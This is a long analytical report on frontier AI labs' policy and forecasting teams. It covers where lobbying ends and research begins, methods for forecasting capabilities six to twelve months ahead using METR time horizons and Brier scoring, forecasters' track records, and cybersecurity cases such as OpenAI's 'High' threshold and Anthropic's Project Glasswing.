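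Clark's October 2026 speech at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank shows how the Institute's work can reach governments. The Chinese news service 财联社 reported, in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), that he gave hundreds of officials a forecast from Anthropic's own model. Under that forecast, US economic output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI kept advancing, up from just over $30 trillion at the time of the speech. Clark said the figure sounded wild. He also asked for international cooperation on unusually strict rules for AI, and for the strictest human oversight of biological research that uses it.

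The forecast has a date and a number, so anyone can check it in 2030 if they can decide whether its condition was met. Clark also used it to argue for regulation, to an audience that included some of the people who would write the rules.

### The DeepMind Institute

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on the effects of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), examines how markets, wages and organizations would change. It argues that the economic transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on how skilled each one is. Alex Imas is Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, and Shane Legg co-founded the company.

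This essay appeared on October 29, a day after Asirvatham and Mokski's essay on the future of the firm. Other titles from the Institute include *Economic policy for AGI* and *The case for reasoning transparency*. The DeepMind Institute clearly covers the same subjects as Strategic Futures, but it is harder to tell from public essays whether it also advises Google DeepMind's leaders or drafts proposals for governments, so it is less certain to fit the definition than the other two.

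### Hard cases

The six features are meant to classify teams. Individual activities have to be judged separately, because a member of a frontier policy team can still lobby and a lobbyist can still pass on good research. US law provides one test, based on who receives a communication and what it is about. Another test, based on function, is whether the communication is meant to produce a government decision that the company wants.

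A researcher might brief Senate staff on a new model's skill at hacking. Senate staff are covered officials, so whether the briefing is a lobbying contact depends on what the researcher says. If the researcher only describes what the model did in tests, there is a good argument that it is not, because the briefing is not about legislation or a government program. If an aide then asks what a cybersecurity bill should require, giving the company's answer is a lobbying contact.

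The briefing may function as lobbying even if nobody mentions a bill. If a lab is asking Congress to fund AI-based cyberdefense, it benefits when aides learn how well AI can attack. If the lab has no such request, the briefing is closer to a public service. Ball described this kind of disclosure as a responsibility in an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. He said OpenAI should be candid with the US government about what it sees at the frontier, so that the government can make informed decisions.

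An employee's public essay proposing a law is easier to classify legally, because of the exception for publications. In the same interview, Ball discussed a post from his newsletter about AI systems that become independent economic actors. He thinks such systems are probably inevitable, and that the law should explicitly forbid them to own property. OpenAI has no obvious need for this law, and a company that sells AI agents might prefer to avoid the restriction. Ball also writes the newsletter without OpenAI's approval. So his proposal functions as advocacy by a person who works at OpenAI, and is hard to see as lobbying for the company.

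Employees' ideas can become company policy, however. In August, Ball and other frontier lab employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged governments to work out how to slow AI development if needed. By October, OpenAI had included "pacing the frontier" among its policy goals and promised proposals on it. The letter may not have caused this. An employee who repeated its argument to a Senate aide in August could plausibly have been speaking for themselves, but by October the same argument would have helped advance OpenAI's position.

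A registered lobbyist who takes an in-house forecast to a private meeting with a committee's staff about a bill is lobbying in both senses, even though the evidence is research. As with the biosecurity paper, the forecaster's own work counts as a lobbying activity only if they intended it for such a meeting. The lobbyist's involvement doesn't make the forecast less accurate, but the committee has to worry about selection, because a lobbyist can present only the forecast that helps their case and withhold the others.

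A chief executive's warning is the hardest case, because readers can rarely separate the person from the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argued that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to an enormously powerful technology in that time. He listed measures that Anthropic had already supported, including transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on work, and said they were not enough.

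The legal exception for publications covers a chief executive's essay as well as an employee's. But much of Amodei's essay functions as lobbying, because it defends policies that Anthropic's registered lobbyists also pursue. To support the claim that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, Amodei linked to one of the Institute's publications. A researcher at the Institute could therefore have no contact with officials and still supply evidence for Anthropic's advocacy.

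OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It lists Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself as authors, which makes the connection between executive and company explicit. But Ball's posts on the company's website carry a note that they reflect only his own views. A warning that recommends no particular measure is less clearly lobbying, but even before a lobbyist brings a proposal, it can make officials more willing to act.

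### How far ahead the teams look

OpenAI describes Strategic Futures as exploring what advanced AI could do to society "over the long term", and uses "long-range" for both its outcomes and its thinking. Ball told Berruezo that the job was to imagine the future as a distribution of millions of possible outcomes, explain which are realistic, and suggest what could steer the world toward the better ones. That is useful, but it doesn't produce dated capability forecasts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a horizon of six to twelve months for its team. Ball did mention that period in the interview with Berruezo, but as the length of time developers might slow the advance of AI while they worked on making models easier to monitor.

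Anthropic comes closer. In March it predicted that the next two years would bring far more dramatic progress than the previous five. The Institute's forecasting effort could in principle work on any timescale, but the agenda does not specify one. The agenda does point out that AI abilities can advance in months while regulators, insurers and infrastructure builders take years to respond, which is why short-range forecasts are valuable.

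Ball's own predictions also support working on the near future. The Harvard Crimson reports that he expects AI incidents to become more severe, larger and faster over the coming months and years, and much of frontier AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis". In *The Silent Consensus*, the published version of the lecture, Ball (2026) expected the month's urgent problem, a wave of newly found software vulnerabilities, to be replaced soon by another. He then set such matters aside to discuss the bigger picture.

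If he is right about crises, legislators will have little time to think when one comes, and will probably turn to whatever workable proposals already exist. Somebody has to write those proposals months in advance, for a specific ability that models are likely to gain. A theory of how to preserve freedom in an automated state would help people choose among the proposals, but a Senate aide could not use it to work out which systems a cybersecurity bill should cover. The staff who test models on OpenAI's Preparedness team and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team are now best placed to predict what that ability will be.

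## How capabilities can be forecast six to twelve months ahead

A lab's best evidence about the near future is a model it has trained but not released. Staff can test the model directly, so they are mainly uncertain about when customers will get it and when competitors will match it. Outsiders have to wait for the launch unless the lab has let in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works under agreed terms about what they may see and publish.

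This evidence helps forecast only a short way ahead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had the model about seven months before the public did. The gap may be shorter now that labs release models more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

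Recent evidence about the gap is poor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included a chart of scores for several unnamed models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compared these with public models and estimated that two of them differed from public models with the same dates by roughly three weeks' worth of progress. This is a single reader's inference from a chart, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how long Anthropic's staff had been using the models.

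Engineers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them. These tests, which outsiders don't see, give some idea of how capable the finished model will be. But training runs can fail, and a model may gain much of its skill late in training through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Testing a checkpoint from before that stage could badly understate what the finished model can do.

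For models that a lab has not started to train, it can combine its computing plans with a scaling law, an equation for the smooth improvement with size that OpenAI had found by 2020. A common form is:

L = aC^(−b) + c

Here L is the model's error at predicting text, C is the computing power used for training, and researchers estimate the constants a, b and c from small models. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, researchers accurately predicted the model's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. They also predicted how often it would solve a set of programming problems. However, larger models had been getting worse on a test of whether they could judge a decision without being misled by its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

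Outsiders know the general form of these equations but not the labs' latest constants or plans. They can't be sure how large past training runs were, either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a model released a year earlier, but said they had extremely wide uncertainty. Both had helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, and follow the subject more closely than almost anyone in government.

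Trends in benchmark scores are much more widely available. Anyone can plot published results and extend the line, though a lab can add results from its unreleased models and see a change of direction sooner. Researchers' judgement is the least reliable evidence, but it is sometimes the only kind, because no graph can show whether a promising new training method will work as well in biology as in programming. Outsiders can survey researchers too, but lab staff will probably get better answers by asking colleagues who have seen recent experiments fail.

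Insiders therefore have their largest advantage when forecasting the next few months. A twelve-month forecast depends more on trends and judgement, so a well-informed outsider can often do nearly as well, with the remaining disadvantage of not knowing the lab's plans.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

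METR times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula that METR originally fitted to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(T)

T is the time a person needs for a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. A higher α means a more able model, and β controls how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero and T equals 2^(α/β), which is the model's time horizon. The formula doesn't include release dates, so a steady doubling of horizons would be a finding about the models rather than an assumption of the method.

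In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

horizon after t months = present horizon × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. With d at 3.6, the horizon after six months is 27 × 2^(6/3.6), or about 86 hours. After twelve months it is about 272 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

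The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) said its original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the 2025 doubling time at about 135 days, or 4.4 months.

| Doubling time | Horizon now | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
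| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 27 hours | 86 hours | 272 hours |
| 4.4 months (2025 rate) | 27 hours | 69 hours | 176 hours |
| 7 months (2019 to 2025 rate) | 27 hours | 49 hours | 89 hours |

The highest forecast is 1.75 times the lowest after six months and about three times the lowest after twelve. After two years the ratio would be more than nine. The spread grows quickly because the doubling time is in the exponent, so a small difference in the assumed rate compounds.

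Policy staff often need to reverse the calculation to estimate when a capability will arrive. The time to reach a given horizon is d × log₂(target / present horizon). For a target of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, that is nine months at the fast rate and eighteen at the slow one. If a government needs a year to pass a rule, the rule would come three months after the capability at the fast rate and six months before it at the slow one.

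The fast rate of improvement could continue or slow down. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Labs could expand that kind of training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep multiplying it once it is a large part. But AI may also be speeding up AI research itself. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

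Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She put her 20th percentile at around 15 hours and her 80th at around 40.

By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, since METR had already estimated Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. But METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original median. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its tasks and the year is not quite over. Still, her original forecast seems to have been right, and a single high measurement was a poor reason to abandon it.

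### How good the starting figure is

Long time horizons have become hard to measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The new tasks in the November report are longer, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

One problem is that long tasks need long human trials. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. With so few long tasks, the results are very imprecise. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

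The time people take to complete a task is uncertain even when METR measures it, because some people are much faster than others and some fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

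If the November figure has an error of that size, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This error multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows as the forecast extends further ahead. At the fast rate, an error of this size in the November figure moves the arrival of any capability by about four months.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor also may not add the same amount of difficulty each time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. It may keep doing so up to 272 hours, but no one has data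 on tasks that long.

The 50 percent in the definition is an average across tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon may be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of an 86-hour horizon therefore doesn't specify which 86-hour tasks the model will be able to do, and a policy about cyberattacks or biology depends on which tasks those are.

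METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure doesn't apply to hard-to-score tasks like these, though models are improving on them.

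### Asking a question that can be scored

A capability forecast needs a date, a measurable outcome and preferably a probability. Many predictions about AI are too vague to be proved wrong. If an executive says that AI will soon transform research, a supporter and a critic can look at the same laboratory two years later and both conclude that they were right.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute worked through this problem for a pilot survey in August 2025. They wanted to know whether automating AI research would make progress dramatically faster, which they defined as at least three times as fast. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines spending on computing power with better methods. If a lab uses twice the computing power, and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

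The final question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. In theory, a panel of experts would decide whether two very different models performed equally well. Even after this effort, METR found signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

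A frontier policy team could turn "AI will be dangerous at hacking" into a testable forecast, such as "By June 30, 2027, a publicly available model will take control of a named test network in at least five of ten attempts, without human help." The team would also have to specify the version of the network, the budget for each attempt, who runs the test and what happens if they withdraw it. People could then agree on whether the forecast came true, even if they disputed whether the test was realistic.

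Forecasters commonly grade such predictions with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens, and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

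People get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a researcher thinks an event is 70 percent likely, reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 90 percent to sound more impressive worsens the expected score to 0.25. This is useful in a company where someone may prefer a more alarming or more reassuring number.

Numerical forecasts can be scored the same way at several thresholds. Cotra's percentiles implied an 80 percent chance that the horizon would exceed 15 hours by the end of 2026 and a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. If it ends the year at 27 hours, each of those forecasts scores 0.04.

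A single score is weak evidence of a team's skill, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70 percent predictions fail three times in ten. Judging a team takes dozens of scored questions, and they should not all concern the same trend. Someone who underestimates reinforcement learning, for example, will probably forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, and those three errors would all come from the same mistake.

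### The track record

Over the past 18 months, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. He judged that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

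| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
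| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd himself had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of about 0.86, close to the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

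Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He had also misread benchmark curves. On a steady trend, a score can take as long to rise from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent, so a very low score can become a respectable one surprisingly fast.

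Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would reach 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised their estimate to around 75 percent. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Todd points out that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

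Todd's ranking of the groups might not hold in a period of slower progress, because optimists look skilled when progress accelerates. Company leaders may have done well partly because they had seen unreleased models, but they also tend to expect fast progress, and this time they were roughly right.

The METR and Forecasting Research Institute pilot compared eight experts in AI forecasting with ten superforecasters. The experts gave a median probability of 20 percent to a threefold acceleration, and the superforecasters gave 8 percent. Participants then gave new probabilities assuming AI had reached certain milestones. If AI could outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5 percent and 18 percent, so most of the disagreement disappeared. AI beating people on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would have changed the forecasts very little, because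 many participants already expected that by 2027.

The pilot had 18 participants, so its results are only suggestive, and the deadline for the main question is more than two years away. For a policy team, the pilot's most useful result is that the month-long projects brought the two groups together. A lab that wants to settle an argument with skeptical officials could ask them in advance which result would change their minds, and then measure that.

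#### Forecasts by the labs

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail, but he gave no probability of success and no test for what would count as an intern.

OpenAI's September target can't be scored because there is no agreed test for it. On a generous reading, OpenAI met the target, since its account that month of how models were speeding up its research describes much of what a company might want from an intern. A stricter reader could point to OpenAI's own data on real internal tasks. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that around the start of September, its models could complete such tasks 80 percent of the time only if they would take a person about 12 minutes or less,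 which is shorter than most human interns' assignments.

Anthropic made a more precise forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined powerful AI as a system with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The system could also use the same software as a remote worker and work on its own for hours, days or even weeks.

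As of early December 2026, the forecast has partly come true and has a few months left. AI has exceeded the forecast's standard in mathematics, where Todd counts hundreds of important open problems it had solved by October. The 27-hour horizon also fits Anthropic's description of tasks lasting days. It is harder to establish that AI meets the standard in "most disciplines". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees. A Nobel Prize winner might fail that test too, but the result suggests that AI's brilliance at mathematics doesn't yet carry over to an ordinary job.

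Some executives have made less accurate predictions over shorter periods. By August, the website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, Altman had said only that this "may" happen, and a prediction worded that way is almost impossible to get wrong.

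The Ledger is anonymous and deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasting in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Such a forecast may still have been useful to a lab preparing a policy, since the alternative was often to prepare nothing.

### From test scores to jobs, use and harm

A team can predict a benchmark score correctly and still badly misjudge the practical consequences. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and months of background knowledge. METR says its estimates of how long the tasks take people are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what an experienced employee would. It also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as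 a whole than when automatic checks score it.

Naam argues that models' time horizons are far shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. He used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate their METR horizons at an 80 percent success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as the same models' horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as their horizon inside Google. The real horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

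Naam lists several objections to his comparison, including that the index may not be an ideal measure and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would make the real horizon look too short, because nobody could have completed them. But they would have to be very common to explain most of a 33-fold gap. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read "86 hours" as "two weeks of an employee's work". It doesn't show that benchmark progress has no practical effect, because software can be useful when it completes many short tasks cheaply.

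Employment and economic output also depend on whether companies buy the model, how they reorganize work around it and what they do with their staff. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and he thinks they have been right so far. So the forecasters who were most wrong about mathematics were fairly accurate about the economy, and someone who had foreseen every benchmark result could easily have wrongly predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

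Experts and superforecasters disagree most about harm. Participants in the pilot also estimated the chances of extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5 percent for every event, while the experts' was above 18 percent. When METR and its partner asked them to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap remained. Superforecasters doubted that capable AI would overcome physical and technical barriers, and they expected people to intervene.

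A lab's researchers have no special knowledge of many of the barriers between a model's capability and an attack. A team might estimate an 80 percent chance that next year's models will be able to help a novice make a particular weapon, a 30 percent chance that someone then tries, and a 25 percent chance that safeguards and the police fail to stop them. The probability of an attack is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 6 percent. If the team is wrong about the police and the chance of failure is 50 percent, the risk doubles to 12 percent. If the team instead became certain that the models would have this ability, its original estimate would rise only to 7.5 percent.

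## How a forecast becomes a policy

A government can do little with a forecast that AI will be good at hacking by next summer. Somebody has to work out which institution should respond, what it should do and how long that will take. Inside a lab, researchers and policy staff have to do this together, because the researchers know which test results to take seriously and the policy staff know who has the power to act and how slowly they tend to move.

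No lab has published a complete procedure for this work. The sequence below is a reconstruction, though labs have documented parts of most steps.

1. Staff agree on the capability that matters. Labs document this step well, because a safety framework has to define the dangerous abilities it covers. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, long before its models came near the levels in it, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
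2. They choose a measurable sign of it. Labs document this in part, by publishing test scores. But a score rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, so experts also have to make a judgement.
3. They collect forecasts from trends, unreleased models and colleagues. This step is mostly reconstruction, since labs tend to publish a conclusion without a probability.
4. They estimate how long a response would take. This is also reconstruction. The nearest thing to a published estimate is in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced an effort to repair important software and warned that defending the world's computer systems "might take years".
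5. They draft the response. Labs document their own safeguards in detail and their proposals to governments less precisely. OpenAI suggests in its policy agenda that officials consider playbooks for containing dangerous models, but doesn't predict when they might need one.
6. They brief the people who must act. Labs confirm that briefings happen and rarely disclose what they told officials.
7. They score the forecast. Anthropic does something similar for its own safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February to build a better internal method of testing its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic gave a deadline of January 1, 2027, stated "moderate confidence", and marked the goal complete in October. No lab appears to publish scores for its capability forecasts in the same way.

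The best evidence that the two groups work together is Anthropic's statement that the Anthropic Institute's analyses of cyber threats feed into Project Glasswing.

### Why six to twelve months is useful

Labs often release new models two or three months apart. OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex 78 days later, with another version in between. A forecast that covered only the next release would have left less than three months to prepare, and few institutions outside a lab can do much in that time.

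Some responses are much faster than others. In May, Anthropic published figures on software repair in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how often a lab can rewrite its own rules.

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Patching one serious flaw found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model | Two weeks on average |
| OpenAI's access program for cyber defenders, from published plan to pilot | 57 days |
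| Waiting period before a software flaw becomes public | 90 days by convention |
| Five successive versions of Anthropic's safety policy in 2026 | Under five months |
| California's Senate Bill 53, from introduction to signature | Just under nine months |
| An international technical standard | Usually about three years |

Six to twelve months is enough time to repair a lot of software, set up an access program or issue guidance under an agency's existing powers, but rarely enough to pass a law from scratch. California's Senate Bill 53 passed quickly partly because legislators had already argued over a more demanding bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Congress can take several years to pass a law.

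A team that looked further ahead would have more time, but its forecasts would be much less precise. If it drafted a detailed rule two years early, it would probably have to guess which systems the rule should cover.

Slow institutions can still use short-term forecasts if their rules leave the details open. Under Senate Bill 53, for example, a lab can add a new danger to its safety framework within weeks, and the existing law will apply to the change. The weakness of this approach is that the lab writes the details.

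### How likely is likely enough?

A team can't prepare for everything its researchers think possible. A simple rule is to prepare when:

p × L > C

Preparing early is worthwhile when pL > C, where p is the probability that the capability arrives before a response would otherwise be ready, L is the loss from being late, and C is the cost of preparing. This is equivalent to p > C/L, so if being late costs ten times as much as preparing, any forecast above 10 percent justifies preparing.

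A team can be right to prepare for something it doesn't expect to happen. If it prepares for many events that it gives a 10 percent chance, and its forecasts are well calibrated, about nine in ten of its preparations will go unused. Going unused doesn't make those nine mistakes, but the team should be able to show that the tenth was useful enough to justify the work on all ten.

The simple rule also assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the expected benefit halves and the forecast has to exceed 20 percent.

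Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for Project Glasswing. Spending $104 million for a 10 percent chance of preventing a loss is worthwhile if the loss would be at least $1.04 billion. That is about 0.2 percent of the annual worldwide cost of cybercrime, which Anthropic puts at around $500 billion. The project's real cost differs from $104 million because the credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, and the figure excludes the time other organizations spend fixing their software.

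Estimating L is the hard part. Someone who describes the loss as catastrophic can justify preparing for almost anything, however unlikely. People also tend to underestimate C, which should include officials' attention and the benefits lost by restricting a useful model. One sensible approach is to prepare in stages. A two-page draft might be worth writing when the forecast is 10 percent, while hiring staff to enforce it might have to wait until the forecast reaches 40 percent.

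### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best case for studying how this works, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published dated warnings and later reported what happened.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity if it can exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), the safety summary for the model released on November 19, placed the model below that level but stated that OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

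The company explained why three weeks later, on December 10, when OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which test hacking skills in a practice setting. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High". It announced plans for an access program for defenders and an advisory group called the Frontier Risk Council. OpenAI shared the warning with Axios before making it public, and Axios reported it in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

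OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card* repeated the forecast for the next model. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. That was 78 days after the November forecast and 57 days after the December warning.

OpenAI had its own safeguards ready on the day. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described training that made the model refuse clearly malicious requests, automated monitoring for suspicious activity, and a pilot program that gave defenders more access once OpenAI had reason to trust them. The company also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. The announcement did not include the advisory council.

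The forecast seems to have been good, but it would be hard to score. It included no probability, and "near future" could have meant anything from a month to a year. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explained that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the February model had reached the threshold, and was acting because it couldn't rule this out. By August, OpenAI had assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High", so at worst the forecast came true within nine months.

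A six-month warning would have had to come in early August 2025, when GPT-5 was scoring 27 percent. Few people would have found that score alarming, but under the decision rule, OpenAI would only have needed to see a modest chance of reaching "High" by February. It could then have told other software companies months earlier to expect many more flaws to fix.

#### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

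On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

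Anthropic was responding to a capability it had already observed, but it relied on a forecast to judge how long the advantage would last. On June 2, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models "within 6 to 12 months" and could release them without adequate safeguards. In the same announcement, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

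It is the clearest published example of a six-to-twelve-month forecast tied to a practical response. Anthropic also created some of the lead time by withholding the model, since attackers couldn't buy access while the partners were repairing their software. But the forecast includes no probability and leaves "many" and "comparable" undefined. Its window opened only this week and runs until June 2027. OpenAI had released a very strong cyber model by September, so at least one competitor reached that level sooner than predicted.

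The preparations went more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. From a separate scan of open-source software, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said that it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period and that its count probably missed some patches. But it also admitted that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

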